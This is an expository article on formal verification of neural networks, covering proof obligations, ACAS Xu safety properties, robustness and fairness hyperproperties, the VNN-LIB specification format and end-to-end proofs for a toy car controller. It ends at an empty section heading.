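# Proof obligations for machine-learning systems: which safety properties can be formally specified, and whether they can be checked commercially

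## What a proof obligation is and how learning changes it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as intended. It starts from a specification, a formula in a fixed logic that describes what the system must or must not do. An engineer or a program then derives proof obligations from the specification and the system. These are precise statements that someone must prove before the system counts as meeting its specification. Discharging an obligation means proving it. Tests and expert judgement can provide evidence, sometimes strong, that an obligation holds, but they do not discharge it.

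The idea of a proof obligation for ordinary software is almost as old as the stored-program computer. Neural networks are also programs, but they are trained rather than written by hand, and that changes which obligations people can write down and how hard they are to prove.

### From a program to a statement of arithmetic

Take a program of one line, y := x + 1, which sets y to the value of x plus one. Its specification has two halves. The precondition, x ≥ 0, describes what holds before the line runs, and the postcondition, y ≥ 1, describes what must hold afterwards. So far this is a question about a machine doing something. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave the rule that turns it into a question about numbers: whatever is to be true of y after the line must already be true of the expression x + 1 before it. Put x + 1 in place of y in the postcondition,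 and y ≥ 1 becomes x + 1 ≥ 1. The program is correct if the precondition guarantees this, so the obligation is:

for all x, x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 ≥ 1.

The obligation no longer mentions the program. Adding one to both sides of x ≥ 0 proves it for infinitely many values of x at once.

If the specification had required y ≥ 2, the same substitution would have produced "x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 ≥ 2", which is false at x = 0. An input that the specification allows but for which the required property fails is called a counterexample. It shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong. In *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs*, Frade and Pinto (2011) therefore distinguish program errors from specification errors, in which the program behaves as intended but the specification describes that behaviour incorrectly.

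Longer programs yield more obligations, but each is still small. If we add a second line, z := 2·y, and require z ≥ 2 at the end, then y ≥ 1 serves as both the postcondition of the first line and the precondition of the second. The second line adds the obligation that, for all y, y ≥ 1 implies 2·y ≥ 2. Alan Turing explained why this helps in a Cambridge talk of June 1949, which *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) places at the start of the field. He compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If only the grand total is written down, the checker has to do the whole sum in one go because of the carries. If the total of each column is written down too, the checker can verify the columns separately. In a program, the column totals are assertions about what is true at intermediate points. Turing wanted the programmer to supply them so that the checker could verify the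 pieces "in any order and quite independently".

Loops also require the programmer to supply a loop invariant, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. An invariant is a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass preserves. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, a tutorial for a proof tool described below, works through a routine that adds up a list of numbers. The invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. This creates three obligations: the invariant holds at the start, where the sum of no numbers is 0; every pass preserves it; and at the end of the list it implies that the total is the sum of the whole list. Once a person supplies the invariant, the tool proves all three automatically.

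Frade and Pinto's example is a program for Fibonacci numbers with seven assignments and a loop. Their rules turn it into nine obligations, one for each assignment and two for the loop. At least one is false as printed. It requires x = 1, y = 0 and i = 1 to imply, among other things, that i ≤ n, which fails when n = 0. Frade and Pinto left the starting condition n > 0 out of the assertions before the loop. The program computes the right numbers, and putting n > 0 back repairs the obligation. A human reader easily misses this kind of mistake, but an automatic tool would probably return the counterexample at once, which is much of the practical case for checking obligations by machine.

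### Verifiers, and what a proof rests on

A verifier is a program that tries to prove an obligation or find a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every obligation. Neither implies the other. For example, a program that always answers "don't know" is sound but useless. Full completeness is impossible for ordinary programs because no procedure can decide every statement in the logic involved. Frade and Pinto therefore expect people to help by supplying invariants or by proving the hardest obligations by hand. An incomplete verifier wastes some of its user's time, but an unsound one is worse because it may report a false property as proved, and the user has no way to tell.

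Automatic solvers and proof assistants do most of the checking of proof obligations. An automatic solver searches for a way to make an obligation false. For the one-line program, it would look for an x with x ≥ 0 and x + 1 < 1, and if it can establish that there is none, the obligation holds. The solvers most widely used for programs are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, such as Microsoft's well-known Z3, which combine a search through true-or-false combinations with built-in procedures for arithmetic and other subjects. With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (called Coq until 2025), a person or another program finds the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic. Outsiders have written further kernels for Lean, in Rust and in Lean itself, so a bug in one can show up as a disagreement with another. Lean (2026) reports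 more than 250,000 installations and lists Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. Roughly speaking, solvers are fast on a narrow range of statements, while proof assistants can express almost any mathematics but need someone to come up with the argument. The two kinds of tool overlap. For the summing routine, a proof assistant generated the obligations and its built-in automation proved them.

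Whatever tool is used, a proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to have its intended meaning. This includes the specification, the models of the machine and the world, and the checker. Hoare illustrated why the model of the machine matters with a miniature computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Given 3 + 1, it might never finish, return 3 (its largest number), or wrap around to 0. Under the first two conventions, the one-line program above still meets its specification (in the first case because Hoare's notation covers only runs that finish). Under the third, y ends up as 0 and the postcondition is false. The proof contains no mistake, but it is about ordinary whole-number arithmetic, which this machine does not follow.

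seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a real list of this kind, for a small operating-system kernel whose C code has a machine-checked proof. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as its model predicts, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The project considers a failure of one of these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof checker. It also considers the list an achievement, since a reviewer can now concentrate on a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The specification needs the same scrutiny. According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal statement matches its informal meaning. That belief has to come from people reading the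 statement.

### What training takes away

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Hoare's substitution works on it as it does on any other program. Suppose someone trains a tiny network to imitate y = x + 1 from a handful of examples, and training produces this (the numbers are invented):

h₁ = max(0, 0.62x + 0.35)
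h₂ = max(0, 0.91 − 0.48x)
y = 1.58h₁ − 0.11h₂ + 0.54

At x = 1, 2 and 3 the network returns 2.03, 3.05 and 4.03, which is close. Keep the old specification, x ≥ 0 before and y ≥ 1 after. Substituting backwards through the three lines gives the obligation:

for all x ≥ 0, 1.58·max(0, 0.62x + 0.35) − 0.11·max(0, 0.91 − 0.48x) + 0.54 ≥ 1.

The obligation is false. At x = 0 the left-hand side is about 0.993, and every other input below roughly 0.007 also fails. Testing the network only at 0.01, 1, 2 and 3 would have missed this. Changing the last constant from 0.54 to 0.55 makes the obligation true.

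The network's proof obligation is as precise as the one for the hand-written program, but it comes without the reasoning needed to prove it. The programmer who wrote y := x + 1 could state the line's purpose, and the proof followed that reasoning. Training produced 0.62 and 0.48 by adjusting the weights until the outputs came near the examples, so no designer can supply the assertion that ought to hold of h₁ and h₂ halfway through. Without intermediate assertions, the checker cannot split the obligation into pieces and must do it all "at one sitting", as in Turing's addition without the column totals. This is easy for two units, but each max(0, z) has two cases, so even a very small network of fifty units can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Verifiers for networks therefore have to work out intermediate statements for themselves, and much of their engineering goes into doing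 so efficiently.

Training data cannot replace an explicit statement of the designer's intentions, because data give the desired output at only finitely many points, whereas a specification covers every input its precondition allows. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the example of robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. The requirement applies even to inputs that appear in no data set, so they argue that a network cannot learn it from data alone.

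Learning also makes preconditions harder to specify. Ideally, a precondition would cover only the inputs that a network will meet in use, so an image classifier would not have to behave well on random static. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of those inputs exists. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples. A proof can show that the network behaves well in those regions, but we can only assume that they cover the inputs it will meet in use, and that assumption belongs in the trusted base.

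### The "verified AI" programme

The attempt to apply these methods to AI goes back to a white paper that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote in July 2016 for a workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University. They revised it in 2017 and again for *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. The 2017 version, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, defines verified AI as the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements. The problem is to determine whether a system S, running in an environment E, satisfies a property φ. A verifier should answer yes, preferably with a proof, or no, with a counterexample. In the one-line program, S was the assignment, φ was the postcondition, and E amounted to the condition x ≥ 0. Their standard example is a self-driving car, for which S, E and φ are all in doubt.

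The environment is the first of their five challenges. Verification engineers usually let the environment do anything within broad limits, so that the proof covers more than can really happen. In rush-hour traffic this produces too many false alarms, because some imaginable behaviour of the other drivers nearly always leads to a crash. It may not even be possible to list all the variables that matter. The second challenge is the specification. In the 2021 talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia asked, "How do you specify 'a car'?" A formula for a network that processes camera images would need a definition of a car in terms of pixel values, and nobody has one. The third is the model of the system itself. The text of a C program or a circuit is fixed and known, but a neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and some systems keep learning after the proof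 is finished.

The fourth challenge is to build computational engines that scale to such systems, handle quantities and probabilities as well as yes-or-no questions, and generate useful training and test data. The last is to design learning systems to be correct by construction, which would require a theory of how learned and conventional parts combine. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues saw no such theory for AI systems.

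For the second challenge, they suggest specifying the whole system when nobody can specify the component, an answer that has been influential. "The car always stays more than a distance Δ from any other object" is easy to write in logic without referring to pixels or the network. This approach seems right, but proving a property of the whole car requires a model of the road, the brakes and the other drivers, so some of the difficulty moves from the second challenge back to the first.

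Three of the five challenges concern the inputs to the verifier, before any proof search begins. For a given safety property, it therefore helps to ask first whether anyone can state it as an obligation, and then whether a person or a verifier can discharge that obligation for a system of realistic size. Neither answer settles whether the check can be sold, which the 2017 list does not address. An obligation is commercially checkable if a paying customer can have it checked routinely, at a known cost, with a result that others accept. Anyone can state and prove the obligation for the corrected two-unit network in a few minutes, but it has no customer. Nobody can yet write the formula for a detector that never misses a pedestrian, though such a detector would have many customers.

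## Properties of a network that can be written as formulas

Most of the obligations that people prove about neural networks have the same shape as the one for the two-unit network. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as:

for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

Here f is the function the network computes, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. For the two-unit network, P was x ≥ 0 and Q was y ≥ 1. Most tools are designed for linear P and Q, meaning that they are built from comparisons between weighted sums and constants.

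Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties in use into three classes. Domain-specific properties depend on what the input numbers represent, such as feet or degrees. Geometric properties depend only on distances between inputs. Hyperproperties compare two or more runs of the network. The domain-specific class comes closest to what an engineer means by safety, and it includes the field's oldest benchmark.

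### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to a family of systems meant to replace the one that large airliners must carry today. Its developers first stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks that replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

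Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers allowed nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. That makes 45 networks. The other five quantities are the inputs to each:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
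- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, also in radians
- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second

Each network has 300 units that each compute max(0, z), and it returns five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

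Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad answer somewhere between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties. (Cordeiro and colleagues count nine, and credit them to the engineers who designed the software.)

| | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, timeout for 4 |
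| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | proved |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
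| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | false |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved |

Property 3 in full is:

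if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The intervals cover fewer cases than the verbal description suggests. "Straight ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees on either side, and the property does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. Katz and colleagues measure angles from −π to π, so both endpoints describe an exactly head-on intruder, but ψ ≥ 3.10 includes only the values near π. Encounters with ψ just above −π are equally close to head-on and would need a further obligation.

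Property 3 covers aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. At those speeds they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn changes the heading by under three degrees. So the property excludes an absurd answer at a moment when no answer is likely to help. That is worth proving, but it falls far short of showing that the networks prevent collisions, which also depends on the aircraft.

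The two failures in the table had different causes. For Property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain it. For Property 2, Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. In Frade and Pinto's terms, the first was a program error and the second a specification error, since 35 networks failed a requirement that nobody, on reflection, wanted to insist on. The bias towards the previous advisory explains why "clear of conflict" might not come first when the intruder is more than ten miles away, but it less obviously explains why it should come last.

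Urban gives a second aviation example in an Airbus talk, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. The network is a surrogate, meaning that it replaces a slower calculation. It estimates braking distance from weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, compares the estimate with the runway length, and outputs either "landing" or "go around". The toy version has twelve hidden units. Its safety property is that, if all six inputs lie between −1 and 1 (their scaled range), then on a runway of length 2,500 the score for "landing" exceeds the score for "go around".

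This property is also easy to state. It rules out needless go-arounds, but a network that approved every landing on every runway would satisfy it. To address overruns, an engineer would have to add the opposite obligation, requiring the network to answer "go around" throughout a region of heavy, fast aircraft and short runways.

### Local robustness

An image classifier has no inputs like ρ or θ. Its inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and no set of intervals on them means "a pedestrian". The usual fallback is a geometric property, local robustness. Take one particular image x̂ and require that:

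for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars stand for a distance. Katz and colleagues measure it as the largest change in any single input, so ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε means no pixel changes by more than ε. For a classifier, the postcondition is often that x and x̂ receive the same label. Because x̂ is fixed, f(x̂) is a constant, so the property has the common form.

A close relative is local equivalence, which concerns two networks f and g:

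for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ.

A company might want to prove that a network is still equivalent to the original after retraining it, or after rounding its weights so that it runs on a cheaper chip. A looser version of this property requires only that the two networks agree on the most likely classes.

Local robustness is popular because anyone can specify it for any network without knowing what the network is for. Its weaknesses also arise because the specification doesn't take that purpose into account.

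The mathematics does not determine ε. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points with five sizes of region. At three points the network was robust at 0.1, the largest size. At the other two the limit lay between 0.025 and 0.05. They conclude that acceptable thresholds will have to be set individually, which leaves open who sets them and on what grounds. This matters if the proof is for sale, because a supplier who may choose ε can nearly always produce a true certificate. Unless x̂ lies exactly on a boundary between two labels, the property holds for some small enough ε. Using a single ε also requires a choice of scale. If the inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second, someone has to rescale them first, and the rescaling determines how many feet count as much as one radian.

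The formula also compares the network's outputs on nearby inputs only with its own output at x̂, which may be wrong. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit, a proof of local robustness establishes that it makes the same mistake for every nearby image. Specifications often avoid this by replacing f(x̂) with a label that a person gave the image, but then the proof depends on that label being correct. ε can also be too large as well as too small. The correct advisory changes at some point as an intruder gets closer, and if the region around x̂ includes inputs from both before and after that change, a robust network gives the wrong advisory for some of them.

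A network can be robust at every input, for every ε, and still be unsafe. A collision-avoidance network that always outputs "clear of conflict" passes every robustness test but violates Properties 3, 4, 5 and 9. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about classifiers: one that always predicts the same class is robust but has very low accuracy. Robustness is useful to know about a network that is already accurate, but on its own it guarantees almost nothing about safety.

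### Why "all realistic inputs" has no formula

A customer wants assurance about the images that the camera will deliver, not about one image in a test set. The natural precondition is "x is a realistic input", but usually nobody can write that as a formula. A formula that was true of exactly the images containing a pedestrian, for example, would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and people train networks because they cannot write such formulas. One could train a second network to recognise realistic inputs and use that as P, but the specification would then contain a learned component with the same problem.

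The inputs to ACAS Xu are five physical quantities with known ranges, so a box of intervals contains every possible encounter. The box also includes some impossible encounters, but these only make the proof harder. Singh and colleagues call properties that hold over such a region "global" and note that they are difficult to formulate for images and text, whose individual features have no clear meaning.

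The usual substitute is a small region of size ε around each data point. This creates one local proof obligation per point, and data sets range from thousands of items to hundreds of millions.

These regions can exclude realistic inputs. For example, suppose a handwritten 7 in white on black, with brightness from 0 to 1, is shifted one pixel to the right. Some pixels along the edge of the stroke change from black to white, a difference of nearly 1. If ε = 0.01, the value in Cordeiro and colleagues' code example, that is nearly a hundred times the permitted amount. The shifted digit is as realistic as the original but lies far outside the original's region. Singh and colleagues describe regions that follow more meaningful changes, such as every rotation of an image by up to d degrees. These are better, but someone has to think of each kind of change in advance.

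Networks also tend to fail some of the local obligations. Singh and colleagues suggest that a deployment standard could require a large fraction of them to hold, and that people could watch for unfamiliar inputs after release and write new specifications when they appear. This seems a reasonable engineering practice. But "the network is provably robust around 94% of test images" (an invented figure) is a statistic about a sample. There is a proof for each image counted as robust, but no proof that the就 same rate will hold for the camera's future images.

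### Properties that compare runs

It is tempting to strengthen local robustness by demanding it at every input at once:

for every x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then f gives x and x′ the same label.

Only a constant classifier can give the same label to every pair of inputs within ε of each other across a connected range. Any two inputs in the range can be linked by a series of steps no longer than ε. The label can't change at any step, so both inputs must have the same label.

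Researchers have found at least two ways around the problem. Katz and colleagues constrain the scores instead of the label: if two inputs differ by at most δ, then each output may differ by at most ε. The scores can then drift gradually until another label wins. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a second approach, confidence-based robustness, which applies only where the network gives its answer with high confidence:

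for every x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is at least κ, then x and x′ receive the same label.

A walk between two labels is now possible, provided it passes through a zone of low confidence.

A property that relates the network's outputs on two inputs, x and x′, with neither fixed, is a hyperproperty. Only a pair of inputs can violate it, not a single run. The standard method is to combine two copies of the network into one with twice as many inputs, so that the property can be stated about a single run of the combined network. Checking it is harder because the combined network has twice as many units and the precondition no longer confines the search to a small region. Katz and colleagues verified such properties only for small networks.

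The boundary between the classes is not entirely clear. Cordeiro and colleagues describe hyperproperties as guarantees for any input, not just those near the data, so they put local equivalence in the geometric class even though it involves two networks. Singh and colleagues classify properties separately by whether they are local or global and by whether they concern one execution or several. This scheme is probably better, because the difficulty of a proof depends on both distinctions.

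Monotonicity is one of the more useful hyperproperties in engineering. Heavier aircraft need longer to stop, so a braking-distance network ought to satisfy:

for every x and x′, if x′ has at least the weight of x and they agree on everything else, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Singh and colleagues also allow postconditions on the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each input. If the rate of change with weight is never negative, the output is monotonic in weight, so the proof has to consider only one run of the network at a time.

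A simple fairness condition has a similar form:

for every x and x′, if they differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, then f(x) = f(x′).

This property is precise and checkable, but weaker than it looks. A lending network that never receives the attribute satisfies it trivially, even if its decisions depend on postcodes that reveal the same information.

Urban applies the same pattern to the runway example, with altitude as the protected attribute. The network must give the same answer for any two situations that differ only in altitude. For a runway of length 1,864, Urban's analysis finds a counterexample in which weight, temperature, speed and wind are at the top of their ranges, slope is at the bottom, and altitude changes from −1 to +1. With the weights on Urban's slides, the estimated braking distance is about 1,656 at altitude −1 and 1,864.2 at +1. The second distance exceeds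 the runway length by 0.2, so the answer changes from "landing" to "go around".

Whether this is a defect depends on what the altitude input means, though the formula is the same either way. Urban's wording, "the altitude at which it is measured", suggests the height at which the crew take the reading, and a warning should not depend on that. If the input is instead the elevation of the airfield, a network that ignored it would be dangerous, because thin air lengthens a landing.

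Security supplies another example. An attacker who can alter some of the training data may plant a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the trained network give an answer of the attacker's choosing. Sun, Usman and colleagues, in *VPN*, turn this into a formula. The network has a backdoor if:

there are a pattern p and a label c such that, for every image x in a test set T, f(p(x)) = c,

where p(x) is the image with the pattern pasted onto it. The obligation is that no such p and c exist. In one of their examples, a Firefox logo makes a network read traffic signs as "turn right". In another, their search recovered small patches from a deliberately poisoned digit classifier, and these fooled it on more than 95% of images although they did not match the attacker's original white square.

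A proof that a network is free of backdoors would be worth paying for, but this formula covers only patterns of a fixed size in a fixed position, and only the images in T. Sun and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, also treats a search that times out as if it had found no pattern, so its verdict "poisoning free" is sound only for runs without a timeout. They offer the formula partly because of "the scarcity of formal properties" in the literature. They seem right about the scarcity, since people have written down and tested few properties apart from robustness and its variants.

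### Languages for writing properties down

A verifier needs the formula in a file. The common format is VNN-LIB, which the tools use in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The network goes in a second file, in a format called ONNX. VNN-LIB 1.0 names the inputs X0, X1 and so on, and the outputs Y0, Y1 and so on. It can express only a search for values that satisfy some conditions, so the user has to negate the property by hand. For Property 3, the file gives the intervals for the five inputs and then states that "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score:

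```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

If the verifier finds values that satisfy all the constraints, including the negated property, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds. If the user forgets to negate the property, the verifier checks whether some allowed input satisfies it instead of whether all of them do.

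This is tolerable for five inputs, but an image needs separate bounds for every pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the one-line robustness formula becomes a couple of thousand lines for a single small picture. Reviewers are unlikely to read all of that carefully, although the proof depends on its being right. VNN-LIB 1.0 also allows only one network per file, so to check a hyperproperty, users have had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX model. The verifier therefore checks a different file from the one the company deploys.

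Version 1.0 also has no formal semantics: no document defines exactly which mathematical statement a given file represents. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers have implemented mutually incompatible variants of the language. Version 1.0 also cannot specify what kind of number the network uses. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a result that is correct for the model can be wrong for the deployed network.

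Two research projects, CAISAR and Vehicle, have built more readable languages on top of VNN-LIB. CAISAR extends WhyML, a language for program verification. A user defines "robust" once and names a data set and a network file, and CAISAR generates the low-level queries for many solvers. It can also handle properties of several networks. Vehicle is a functional language that records the dimensions of each array in its type, so before any proof search begins, it can reject a specification that passes a 28-by-28 image to a network that takes another size. It can also turn a specification into a training objective, or export a proved property to the proof assistant Agda for use in a larger proof. However, it connects to far fewer solvers than CAISAR. In both languages, the robustness specification for a whole data set takes about half a page, which is short enough for a reviewer to check.

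VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues described in May 2026, repairs much of the format underneath. A file can now declare several networks, and state that two of them are the same model or share a structure but not their weights. This lets a solver reuse what it learns about one copy when it analyses the other. Urban's altitude property, for instance, would begin roughly like this:

```
(declare-network f
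  (declare-input X real [1,6])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,6])
  (declare-output V real [1,2]))
(assert (== X[0,0] U[0,0]))   ; same weight
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))   ; same temperature
(assert (> Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))    ; f: landing
(assert (> V[0,1] V[0,0]))    ; g: go around
```

Further lines would equate speed, wind and slope, leave altitude free and give the ranges. The word "real" is also new. It lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, so the answer may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of the deployed version. Users can require the actual arithmetic by writing a type such as float32 instead. Files can also refer to hidden units, which version 1.0 could not.

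Some of the old complaints still apply. Users must write the negation of the property they want to prove themselves, and each comparison can only involve individual numbers, so an image needs separate bounds for every pixel. Tools like CAISAR and Vehicle will have to keep hiding these details from users.

Roy and colleagues also give the language a formal semantics, and have encoded the whole standard in Agda to check that it is consistent. Several solver teams have committed to supporting it, and the plan was to use it for benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026. But the meaning of a file depends on the meaning of the network it refers to, and ONNX has no formal semantics, so two verifiers could both follow VNN-LIB 2.0 exactly and disagree about what the same network computes. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's documentation for convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, describes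 the calculation in one sentence with no mathematics. Roy and colleagues list exactly what a network format must define, and leave the definitions themselves to ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to write them for a subset of ONNX called the Safety-Related Profile, but by May 2026 it had not announced a release date.

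## From a property of the network to safety of the system

The ACAS Xu networks take distances in feet. If a programmer connects one of them to a sensor that reports metres, an intruder 1,700 feet ahead is entered as 518, and the network gives advice for an intruder at 518 feet. The proof of property 3 is still valid, since the network has not changed, but it does not apply to this encounter because the property covers an input of 1,700 and not 518.

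Mistakes like this are possible because a network only maps lists of numbers to lists of numbers, while safety concerns aircraft, roads and people. Showing that a property of the network makes the system safe requires further proof obligations, which call for different tools.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, divide a system that contains a network into four parts:

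- The encoder e turns quantities that people can interpret, such as a position in metres, into the numbers that the network takes.
- The network f turns those numbers into other numbers.
- The decoder u turns the network's output into something that people can interpret again, such as a change of velocity.
- The environment E is a model of everything else, including the vehicle, the road and the weather.

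Applying e, then f, then u gives a single function, written u∘f∘e. The obligation that matters for safety is

P(E, u∘f∘e),

where P is a property of the whole system, such as "the car never leaves the road". A network verifier can only prove statements about f. The embedding gap is the distance between a statement of that kind and a statement about the things that the numbers stand for.

To cross it, Daggitt and colleagues look for two intermediate properties. Q is a property of the function from interpretable inputs to interpretable outputs, and it has to be strong enough to guarantee P in the environment E. R is a property of the bare network, and it has to be strong enough to guarantee Q. (In the previous section, P and Q were a precondition and a postcondition. Here they are properties of a whole system and a whole function.) This leaves three obligations:

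| Proof | Obligation | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | for every function h, Q(h) implies P(E, h) | proof assistant, such as Agda or Rocq |
| Embedding | for every network g, R(g) implies Q(u∘g∘e) | no established tool; Vehicle is an attempt |
| Network | R(f) | network verifier, such as Marabou |

The words "for every" mean that the environment and embedding proofs do not depend on the particular network, so a company that retrains its network only has to prove R(f) again.

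The network and the system around it are different kinds of object, so they are verified with different tools. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred units, whereas specialised verifiers had handled networks with millions. Neither kind of tool suits the embedding proof. Encoders and decoders can contain arbitrary code and discrete objects, which network verifiers can't reason about. A proof assistant can, but its user would have to write R by hand, perhaps over tens of thousands of inputs with no individual meaning. The default has been to write the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and to judge informally that the versions agree.

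With Vehicle, the user writes Q, e and u once, and the compiler derives R. Daggitt and colleagues have proved this translation sound and checked the proof in Agda, though they have not done the same for the step that exports the result to a proof assistant. When Cordeiro and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2025, they knew of no other language that supported this step.

### A car in a cross-wind

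Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car that drives along a straight road six metres wide while an unpredictable wind pushes it sideways. The car has a noisy sensor for its sideways position. At each time step, a controller c receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in sideways velocity. If p is the position, v the car's own sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the sensor reading, the model is:

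pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + vₙ + wₙ₊₁
sₙ₊₁ = pₙ₊₁ + εₙ₊₁
vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + c(sₙ₊₁, sₙ)

Here ε is the sensor error. The system property P is that |pₙ| ≤ 3 at every step, provided the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

The property Q that suffices for this is:

for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

In other words, the controller's output must be within 1.25 of y − 2x, where x is the current reading and y the previous one. To see why this keeps the car on the road, call the discrepancy d and the latest change in the wind δ. The controller knows neither the wind nor the car's velocity, but together they account for the last movement: vₙ + wₙ₊₁ = pₙ₊₁ − pₙ. Substituting this into the model makes all the old positions cancel and leaves

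pₙ₊₂ = d + δ + εₙ − 2εₙ₊₁.

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3, the distance in metres from the centre of the road to its edge. A car within 3 metres of the centre also produces readings within 3.25, so Q applies again at the next step, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives. The 3-metre bound works like a loop invariant, and Daggitt and colleagues prove it in Agda by induction. The first step is safe if, for instance, the car starts on the centre line in still air with no sideways velocity.

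The controller is a small network with three layers. Its encoder converts readings between −4 and 4 metres into numbers between 0 and 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8, and its decoder leaves the output alone. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and R is:

for all x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + f(x₀, x₁) < 5.25.

Readers can't easily tell that this formula is about a car, which is a good reason not to ask people to write or review it. Vehicle generates the formula and has Marabou search for a counterexample to each of the two inequalities. If Marabou proves that neither has one, the car stays on the road in the model.

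The theorem's assumptions are exact and demanding. The four numbers add up to 3, which leaves no margin, so if the sensor can be off by 0.3 instead of 0.25, the bound rises to 3.15 and the proof fails. The model also limits how much the wind can change at each step but not how strong it can become. If the wind strengthens by 1 at every step, then after fifty steps it pushes the car 50 metres sideways per step, and the car stays on the road only because the model lets the car build up an equal and opposite velocity. The model also treats the car as a point, so a car two metres wide could satisfy the theorem with a metre of its body over the edge of the road.

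Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario, and it doesn't need a network, because the formula c(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies Q with d = 0 and keeps the car within 1.75 metres of the centre. They suggest designing real systems so that the safety-critical properties remain provable while the network serves other goals, such as reaching a destination. That seems sensible for steering, but engineers use networks for vision because they have no formula that does the job.

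### When the sensor is a camera

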